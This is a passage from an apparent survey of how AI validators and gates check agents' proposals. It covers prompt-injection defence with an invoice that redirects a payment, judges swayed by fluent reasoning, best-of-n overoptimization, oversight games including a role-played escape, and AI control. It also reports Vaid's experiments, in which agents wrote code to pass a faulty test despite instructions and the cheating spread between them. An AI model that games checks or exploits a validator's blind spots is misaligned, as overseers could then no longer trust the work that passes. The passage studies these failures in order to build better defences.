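The arithmetic results show that "just revise" is not a safe default. The model could reread an instruction to check its compliance, but it had nothing new to consult about a finished calculation, and it spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions when asked to revise. An informed judge didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the arithmetic problems and still made the results slightly worse, while an informed Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results on all three tasks.

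Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions before most of the runs. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the criteria they had set. Most of the failures were numerical predictions from a theory of control systems that inspired the work, while the main contrasts between blind and informed judges mostly held. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The results are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

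### Who wrote each piece of text

The right verdict on a passage can depend on who wrote it. "Transfer the payment to account C" is an instruction if the user typed it and an attack if it appears in an invoice. A validator that receives all the text as one block can't always tell which it is, so it must also be shown where each passage came from.

PROVISO, from Yan and colleagues, uses this information when it chooses what to commit. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice gives the amount but also contains a planted line redirecting the money to C, and the agent proposes to pay C. PROVISO receives four things:

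- trusted text, which comes from the user and the company that runs the agent
- external text, which the agent read along the way
- the proposed action
- an alternative, which is either a refusal or another way of doing the task.

An encoder turns each passage into numbers, and PROVISO adds a learned label for the passage's role, so the same sentence produces a different input when it comes from the invoice. A small neural network retrieves the relevant passages, compares them and retrieves again. In the example, it could detect on the first reading that the recipient differs from the user's, and on the second that C came only from the invoice. It then estimates the value of each action, counting both safety and usefulness, and commits the better one. Developers can shift the balance towards blocking. For tool calls, PROVISO blocks whenever the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.5%.

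CaMeL also labels text by origin, but it applies fixed rules, whereas PROVISO learns from examples which external details are acceptable. PROVISO can therefore accept the amount from the invoice, but it offers no guarantee.

| Task | Validator | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tool calls | PROVISO | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| | TS-Guard | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| Malicious add-ons for agents | PROVISO | 17.3% | 1.0% |
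| | SkillGate | 36.7% | 1.3% |
| | Sentry, with a language model | 0% | 8.3% |

On a third task, it cut the benchmark's harm score to zero by refusing harmful requests, and the agent still completed all 80 harmless tasks.

The benefit of having an alternative is clearest on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted attacks. PROVISO chose between two complete runs of each task, one by an ordinary agent and one by an agent with stronger defenses. Its choices completed 2,147 of the 2,516 attacked tasks without letting the attack succeed, compared with 2,066 for always taking the ordinary run and 2,034 for always taking the defended run. The method requires carrying out both runs in a copy of the environment first, which is possible in a test but not with a real bank.

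The comparison with other validators gives PROVISO an advantage, because Yan and colleagues trained it on examples from each benchmark and used the rivals as released. They also didn't test it against attacks designed to fool it. There is little evidence that the origin labels produce these results. Removing them in the add-on test lowered PROVISO's score by half a point out of 100, which could be chance. The "trusted" text in that test was the add-on's own description of its purpose, which a malicious author would also write, so the labels may not have been able to help much. Replacing the passages PROVISO had selected with others from the same add-on lowered the score by 21 points. Like the 11% result, this suggests that much of PROVISO's performance comes from finding the relevant passage.

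A controlled payment test gives more support for showing the validator the origin of information. Without the second retrieval, the share of payments handled correctly fell from 88% to 79%, and the drop was much larger when the external text contradicted what the user had authorized.

### Where a validator's advantage can come from

The examples so far suggest six things that can help a validator catch a mistake. The *principal* is the person or organization the proposer works for.

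| Advantage | What the validator can notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's intention | An action that nobody authorized | The user meant only the local branches |
| Facts about the environment | A false assumption | The airline has already cancelled the flight |
| Source material | A claim that contradicts its source | A retrieved passage gives the building cost |
| Test results | Code that looks right but fails | A path outside the permitted folder opens |
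| A narrower task | An error buried in a long piece of work | A debate judge reads one transaction of 1,024 |
| Several candidates | A question that has more than one plausible answer | Two reports give different revenue figures |

The items in the top four rows give the validator new information, so they can help it distinguish two proposals that look identical. A narrower task adds no information, but it helps when the validator already has the evidence and would otherwise overlook it, as with the long documents that the judge had but apparently couldn't use. Having several candidates helps a little in both ways, since a second answer is new information and also shows the validator where to look.

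Some of the validators described earlier have such advantages. For example, the exchange classifier also reads the question, and OpenAI's code reviewer can search the whole project.

### One model as proposer and validator

None of these advantages requires a better model. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used the same model weights to do office tasks and to check the results. The tasks involved reports, spreadsheets and code, and the validator had no access to reference answers.

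The model attempts each task ten times, and the validator receives all ten results along with the original files and tools for searching and calculating. It works in three steps, each time with the same model:

1. One copy looks for points on which the attempts disagree and checks the rival versions against the files.
2. Another copy, which can't see the first one's work, looks for mistakes in what all the attempts agree on, including requirements that they all missed.
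3. A fresh copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts use the draft report and give 100 million dollars, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million dollars. A vote would choose the wrong figure. The first check shows from the version history that the final report replaced the draft, and the second shows that the accounts are in euros. The corrected answer, 120 million euros, appeared in none of the attempts.

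These are the average scores on five benchmarks, each scored out of 100:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| The attempt most consistent with the others | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Choice by a validator with files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Choice by VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Choice and correction by VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best possible choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

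About half of the improvement from choosing came from access to the files and tools. The rest came from dividing the work and from a library of 18 written guides to common mistakes, such as a growth rate that covers the wrong years. Without the guides, the corrected score for Opus fell from 56.1 to 53.8. People wrote the guides, so the validator had some human knowledge that the proposer lacked, even though both had the same weights. Zhang and colleagues later had the model write its own guides from graded failures, and these worked better than the human ones on new tasks, though somebody still had to supply the grades.

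The ten attempts helped mainly by disagreeing. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, at least one attempt by Opus was right on 74% of disputed points, but the most common answer was right on only 47%. The validator's choice beat the average attempt by 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed and by 0.6 when they all gave the same answer. Unanimity was no proof of correctness, since 34% of the values on which all ten agreed were wrong. (A later section discusses errors that the proposer and validator share.)

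Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, but producing the study's 26,000 or so attempts cost over $100,000, or roughly $40 for each set of ten. That expense may be reasonable for a bank's financial model, but not for approving a shell command. VeriHarness always delivers an output, so these scores don't measure how often it would wrongly accept or reject a proposal if used as a gate.

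### What to withhold

A proposer's explanation is harder to classify than a source document or a test result, because it may help the validator find the evidence quickly or make a wrong answer sound right. To avoid the second risk, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from auto mode's input.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured both effects in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions, 23.2% of them correctly. Other models then judged each answer, once by itself and once with the reasoning that led to it. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's published figures.

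| Judge | False acceptance, answer alone | False acceptance, with reasoning | False rejection, answer alone | False rejection, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning persuaded the weak judge to accept almost everything. The stronger judges found flaws in it and accepted far fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected right answers with poor reasoning. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. If 90% of the answers had been right and the error rates had stayed the same, the reasoning would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 89% to 60%. The 90% case better represents what happens at a gate, because most proposals that reach one are good.

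Skill at judging a weak proposer's reasoning didn't protect the judges from a strong one. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, all the judges accepted more of them after reading its reasoning. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers hadn't changed. The judges evidently responded to how smoothly the reasoning read as well as to what it established. They had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, so judges allowed to reason might do better.

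Explanations can also determine what a validator checks. In debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge made at least 89% of its false acceptances on visual puzzles after adopting the proposer's rule and rerunning the proposer's own worked examples, without ever trying the rule on the grid that the puzzle asked about. In 35–70% of its false acceptances on programming problems, the judge ran only test cases that the debaters had supplied.

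Some parts of an explanation are easier to check than others. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether a model could spot altered steps in mathematical reasoning. The altered steps it caught were more likely to contain fractions, roots or other concrete expressions, and those it wrongly accepted were more likely to be full of phrases like "just need". An explanation doesn't show what it leaves out, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect.

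These results suggest that the validator should see a statement by the proposer only if it can check the statement against something the proposer didn't write. Otherwise, it should see the underlying fact instead, where possible. For example, it should see the server's record of who created a branch rather than the proposer's claim that "This branch is definitely mine." The statement "Passage 1 gives the cost" is fine to show because the validator can read passage 1. For a pull request's description, the purpose of the change can come from the issue it is meant to resolve, while a test should replace the claim that the code works.

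What to show a validator depends on what it can check. A strong model can check a proof line by line, but a weak model may simply be persuaded by it and would do better seeing only the answer. Text that the proposer didn't write can also be unsafe, because an attacker may have written it, as with the web pages that auto mode withholds.

Even if an explanation passes the rule, the validator could record a verdict on the evidence before reading the explanation, and then change that verdict only by citing something it has checked. This would keep the proposer from deciding where the validator looks first. None of these studies tried that order, so it is only a suggestion.

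Material from neutral sources can also mislead a validator. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a correct, human-written summary of a news article along with the article. The judge then flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%, apparently because it treated anything missing from the human summary as an error. A reference answer did help on factual questions with a single right answer. Few people would have predicted that the human summary would make the judge less accurate, so a team should test each input by running the validator on the same labeled proposals with and without it and comparing both error rates.

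## When the validator is weaker than the proposer

A validator can have all the relevant evidence and still miss an error because it can't follow the proposal. This becomes more likely as proposers become more capable. A weaker validator can work only where checking a proposal is easier than producing a good one. This difference in difficulty is the *verification gap*, and it varies a lot between kinds of work.

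### Where checking is easier than producing

The gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it is widest for some kinds of computation, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, where checking takes only a multiplication. Similarly, checking a proof with a proof kernel or a program with a test suite is easier than writing the proof or program.

Even in mathematics, an easy check may cover only part of a question. Substitution confirms in seconds that $x=3$ solves $x^2=9$, but it doesn't reveal that $x=-3$ does too. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which classifies verification methods, points out that the most common checks can confirm proposed answers but can't prove that none is missing.

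Running code is an easy check only if someone has already written good tests, and writing a fair test for a task may be nearly as hard as doing the task. *Veritas* (2026) measured how well AI tools write checks for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work for agents. Its own tool's checks rejected 97% of submissions that did nothing, but they also rejected 55% of the reference solutions. Only one of the ten setups compared accepted more than half of the reference solutions, counting a missing verdict as an error.

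For facts, the gap between checking and producing is narrower and less dependable. Recognizing a name is easier than recalling it, but a model that has never seen the fact can do neither, however long it reasons. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, though with more training, production usually caught up. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

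The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real data from 2002 to 2024. For closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, which many sources repeat, the models' ability to produce the correct figure caught up with their ability to check it in the more recent years. For lottery numbers, which few sources repeat, it never fully caught up. A model is therefore better at checking facts than at producing them only for facts it has seen a few times, and a gate's owner rarely knows which facts those are.

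A validator can also fail when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave only the new answer when asked the question, but confirmed either answer when asked to check it. A gate built on such a model could approve a proposal that relied on the outdated answer.

Many people can recognize good prose without being able to write it, but nobody can measure a validator's error rates in matters of taste, because there is no agreed right answer. Long agent tasks usually have a right answer, but it can be hard to tell from a long record of commands whether the agent reached it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks. Ordinary AI judges often gave complex attempts the same score and so couldn't pick out the successes,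 which means that recognizing a good attempt on this benchmark has become harder than producing one.

### What a gate does to the odds

Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are right, so the odds that a proposal is right are 9 to 1. A gate that accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones lets through 855 right and 5 wrong, so the odds that an accepted proposal is right rise to 171 to 1.

In general, let $c$ be the share of proposals that are right, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. The gate accepts a share $c(1-r)$ of all proposals correctly and a share $(1-c)a$ wrongly. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted proposal is right:

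$$\frac{c\,(1-r)}{(1-c)\,a}=\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-r}{a}.$$

Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by the ratio of the validator's acceptance rate for right proposals to its acceptance rate for wrong ones, which is 95/5 = 19 in the example. If the validator decides by coin toss, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses this formula as the basis of a general theory of building reliable systems from unreliable parts.

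Halving the false acceptance rate doubles the ratio of good to bad proposals among those accepted, while cutting the false rejection rate from 5% to zero raises it by only about 5%. For blocked proposals, the false rejection rate largely determined what share of the blocks were correct. So a team should reduce false acceptances if it wants to trust what gets through, and false rejections if it wants fewer needless interruptions.

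### A better proposer can give worse results

The ratio depends on the proposer as well as the validator, because some proposers make errors that are harder to spot. Suppose a team replaces a proposer that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 98% of the time. The validator missed 5% of the old proposer's errors, but it misses 45% of the new one's because they are subtler.

| Out of 10,000 proposals | Old proposer | New proposer |
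|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Right and accepted (95%) | 8,550 | 9,310 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong and accepted | 50 | 90 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 0.58% | 0.96% |

The new proposer makes a fifth as many mistakes, but nearly twice as many get past the validator. A miss rate of 45% is plausible, since the best AI reviewer missed about that share of wrong Django patches that had already passed their tests.

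The change may still be worthwhile. With the new proposer, the validator accepts 760 more right proposals and 40 more wrong ones, so the team benefits overall if a wrong proposal does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably the case for draft emails, but probably not for changes to a payment system.

The accepted work gets worse only if the false acceptance rate grows by a larger factor than the proposer's odds of being right. Here the odds grow from 9 to 49, a factor of 5.4, while the false acceptance rate grows ninefold. If the gate accepted less than about 27% of the new proposer's errors, the accepted work would be better than before.

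### How validators cope with stronger proposers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how much harder it is to catch the errors of stronger models. They had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One validator, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference doesn't come from giving the stronger model harder problems.

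Weak models often contradict themselves or make slips that a reader can spot. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a correct solution.

Harder problems instead made validators reject more right answers. The validators tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the validator had made a mistake in its own solution.

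A stronger validator didn't always help. On the hardest problems, and when the proposer was strong, GPT-4o as a validator improved results little more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models are old now, but the results are about how the proposer and validator compare, so they may still hold when both are newer.

The study doesn't show a better proposer giving worse results. With GPT-4o as the validator, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on a set of fairly easy problems, but the larger model stayed ahead. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate rose by a factor of 2.6, from 32% to 83%, but Qwen3-32B's odds of being right almost certainly improved by more than that. A gate that already passes 83% of errors can't get much worse, while one that passes 5% can get up to 20 times worse. Teams with the best gates therefore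 risk the largest decline in gate performance when they upgrade the proposer, and they should measure the gate again on the new proposer's own mistakes.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) also reports better results from stronger proposers. Among short programs that had passed a benchmark's basic tests, the weaker the model that wrote them, the larger the share that failed more thorough tests. Basic tests may be less vulnerable to a strong proposer than an AI judge is, because a persuasive argument for a faulty program doesn't change what the program returns.

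In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to mislead or outwit the other. For each game, they fitted curves relating a model's skill on each side to its general rating on the Elo scale from chess. A 400-point lead on that scale means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven.

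In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In a game about flaws hidden in code, capability helped the writer more than the reviewer because stronger writers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they hid their flaws better.

The researchers then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer started 400 points below the model it oversaw. They allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one.

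| Game | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The table is a poor guide to which method to use, because the games have different baselines. Debate looks much safer than the rest, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right about half the time by guessing. The table does suggest that a weaker overseer can't rely on a chain of intermediate models to make up for a large capability gap, at least in games this simple. *AI control* is the study of how to use a strong model safely even if it may be working against its overseers, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its work.

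### Combining weak validators

Combining several validators may work when no single one is good enough. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined up to 33 models that judge or score answers. Their accuracy varied widely, so a plain average gave the less accurate ones too much influence. Weighting each model by its accuracy improved results by up to 11.2 percentage points, but the usual way to learn the weights requires thousands of answers that somebody has already marked.

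Their system, Weaver, estimates the weights almost entirely from how often the validators agree. Suppose half of a set of answers are right, and validators A, B and C each err equally often on right and wrong answers. A and B agree on 74% of the answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their mistakes are independent and each does better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. For example, A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of the time. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, using a small marked sample to estimate how many answers are right.

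When Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question and Weaver chose among them, accuracy averaged 87.7%, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a more expensive reasoning model. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computing power for checking. But Weaver, like VeriHarness, always returns an answer, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would work as a gate.

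The method relies on mistakes being independent. If A and B share a misconception, their agreement looks like accuracy, and Weaver gives both too much weight.

The same assumption causes trouble when a proposal has to pass several gates in a row. By Aksu's formula, two independent gates with a ratio of 19 would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 3,249 to 1. But errors that get past the first gate tend to be harder for the next one to catch, as with the subtle bugs left over after automated tests. Han (2026) calculates the effect in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In one example, half the proposals are correct, and each gate accepts every correct proposal and catches 70% of errors on average. After five gates, 0.24% of the accepted proposals are wrong if the gates are independent, compared with 4.7% if their verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3.

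There may also be a minimum error rate that adding gates cannot reduce. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are right and every gate misses the same 10 of the 100 errors. Even after a hundred gates, at least 1.1% of the accepted work is wrong. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the size of the effect in real systems is unknown, but his advice to change the kind of check rather than add more of the same follows from the arithmetic alone.

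### Trying again until something passes

A proposer that can try again gives the gate more chances to fail. If each bad proposal has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five gets through is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. After 22 tries, it is 90%. Claude Code and Codex allow at most three refusals in a row, which limits the chance to 27% for an unbroken run of bad proposals.

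Real attempts are rarely independent. A gate that detects a destructive command once will probably detect it again, so retrying is less effective. But explaining each refusal can make the next attempt more likely to pass.

Retrying also changes which tasks get answers. Suppose a gate accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 1% of accepted answers are wrong on an easy question that the proposer gets right 90% of the time, compared with 91% on a hard question that it gets right 1% of the time. The gate accepts only about 11% of attempts at the hard question, so one try usually produces no accepted answer. With 20 tries, the chance of getting an accepted answer rises to 90%, but that answer still has a 91% chance of being wrong.

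Stroebl and colleagues found this effect in programming tasks where basic tests decided which programs were accepted. They assigned a value to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. Even without counting the compute used, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty was larger than the value, the best number for some weak models was zero. For some models, even unlimited retries would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

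### Choosing the highest score

Many systems generate several candidates and keep the one the validator scores highest, a method called *best-of-n* selection. This favors good answers, but also answers that the validator overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic demonstration. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used these to choose the best of $n$ answers. As $n$ grew, the true score, from the large model, first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

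$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual answers. It is 0 when there is only one answer to choose from, about 0.8 with four and about 2.4 with 1,000. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early benefit and $\beta$ the harm from exploiting the validator's errors, so the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on 60,000.

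A simpler model explains part of this. Suppose the true quality of the candidates and the validator's scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show that the expected quality of the chosen candidate, in standard deviations above average, is

$$\rho\times\mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n \text{ scores}].$$

Selection acts only on the validator's score, so it doesn't improve the aspects of quality that the score doesn't track. Among 100 candidates, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect validator, the chosen candidate's quality is also 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, but this falls to 1.25 if the score's correlation with quality is only 0.5. That imperfect validator needs almost 600 candidates to match a perfect one with 10.

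In this model, adding candidates always helps, so the model can't explain why the true score eventually fell. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the outcome depends on how often the validator makes very large errors. An extremely high score may come from an excellent answer or from a huge error, and if huge errors are common enough, such a score is no longer evidence of quality.

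| The validator's errors | Quality of the chosen answer as candidates increase |
|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, so huge errors are extremely rare | Keeps improving |
| Laplace-distributed, so huge errors are somewhat more common | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, so huge errors happen now and then | Returns to the average |
| Bell-shaped, but largest on bad answers | Can fall below the average |

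The last row is the worst because picking an answer at random would beat using the validator. In tests on real answers from several models and subjects, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. Those tests used at most 32 answers per question, and Gui and colleagues point out that a validator that works well with 32 may still fail with 1,000.

A validator's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how often it will select a bad answer. When it picks the highest-scoring of 64 candidates, that candidate comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a team should check how good the highest-scoring answers are.

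Reddy M and Karmakar also tested AI judges of the kind used today on programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges scored the programs without running them, and the researchers then ran the real tests. On one benchmark, a weak judge achieved 83.5% of a perfect judge's result when choosing between two programs, but only 72.9% when choosing among 32. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant decline. Several of the researchers' other predictions failed. For example, they predicted that a weak validator's choices would eventually get worse in a larger artificial test, but the choices only stopped improving.

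A weak validator can approve bad work even when the proposer isn't trying to deceive it. On 13% of the usable problems, the weak judge gave a high score to at least one nearly worthless answer among 32 honest attempts. When the researchers instead told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of its code was correct.

More training data for the validator helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used in training. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Selecting more aggressively among proposals than the data supports gains nothing and risks exploiting the validator's errors.

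### When proposers learn what passes

Training a proposer on a validator's verdicts can have a stronger effect than selection, because the proposer keeps what it learns. In one test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a validator that wrongly accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. Its false acceptance rate stayed below 30% during training in most settings, but rose to around 50% in some as the model learned to write answers of that length. Random errors at the same rate would have given the model no pattern to learn. The model found the flaw most easily when the range was wide or close to the length of its normal answers.

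Even without training, agents can also learn what a validator accepts by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy that test and to report any task they couldn't complete. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests. Agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier programs and the verdicts on them.

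Only 4% of the agents whose teammates had submitted only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those who had seen a cheat accepted. Suppose a better gate had accepted 95% of honest work and 5% of cheats. Cheats would make up about 0.2% of the accepted work if 4% of agents cheated, but 45% if 94% did. One false acceptance can therefore make the work a good gate accepts much less reliable, because it can lead more agents to cheat.

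Rejecting the cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Reversing an earlier acceptance, with a note that the cheater had been penalized, lowered the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if the check hadn't already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict, compared with 82% when it showed "accepted".

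The size of these effects probably depends heavily on the setup. No honest program could pass, so a teammate's cheat showed agents the only method that worked. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also depend on the proposer. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents can't read and so can't tailor their code to. Other agents can still copy rejected work from a shared record. Removing it might stop the copying, but Vaid leaves that experiment to future research.

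## When the validator shares the proposer's blind spots

A validator won't catch a mistake it would have made itself, and a second validator adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Some software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs safer by writing several versions of each one.

### Programs that failed together

In *N-version programming*, separate programmers write N programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself and backup procedures took over. Such designs depend on the programs failing independently. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, two independent programs fail together on one in a million.

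Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

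Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests, so joint failures were about ten times as common as the theory predicted.

One of the shared faults was in a check that three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° when the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180° case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, since the students were told not to discuss the work and each of these faults appeared in programs from both universities.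 Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Testing may also remove each programmer's slips and leave the common misconceptions, much as automated tests leave the subtle bugs for a code reviewer.

The experiment covered one problem and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson don't claim that the result holds for all software. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment. Several versions may still be better than one, but the result shows that nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates.

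### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose two checkers examine the same false claims. The first accepts a share $p_1$ of them and the second a share $p_2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as the checkers make more of their mistakes on the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

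The first term is how often the proposer and validator would both err if their errors were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. If each has a 10% error rate, the first term is 1%. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 9% = 2.7%, for a total of 3.7%.

| Error rates of the two checkers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
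| 10% and 5% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 5% and 5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Even a modest correlation therefore multiplies the number of errors that get past both checkers. A team can lower that number by making the checkers less alike or more accurate. If each checker errs 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, halving one checker's error rate helps slightly more than cutting the correlation by a third.

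The formula also applies to a proposer and a gate if the proposer counts as the first checker, because it accepted the false claim when it proposed it. At a correlation of 0.3, the gate accepts 37% of the proposer's false claims (3.7% out of 10%). In a test on false claims in general, it would accept only 10%, so a gate's error rate in use can be nearly four times its error rate in testing.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

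Language models learn from much of the same text, so we expect them to share some mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Among 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

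Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models with different company names can also be closely alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

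The researchers then used each of several models as a judge by treating its answers as the answer key. If the judge's answer for the capital of Australia is Sydney, it marks "Sydney" as correct and "Canberra" as wrong. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and tended to overrate those from its own provider most. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers wrong wherever their own answers were mistaken.

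In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even though they could revise their judgment after reading each answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so it isn't just that good models resemble good judges.

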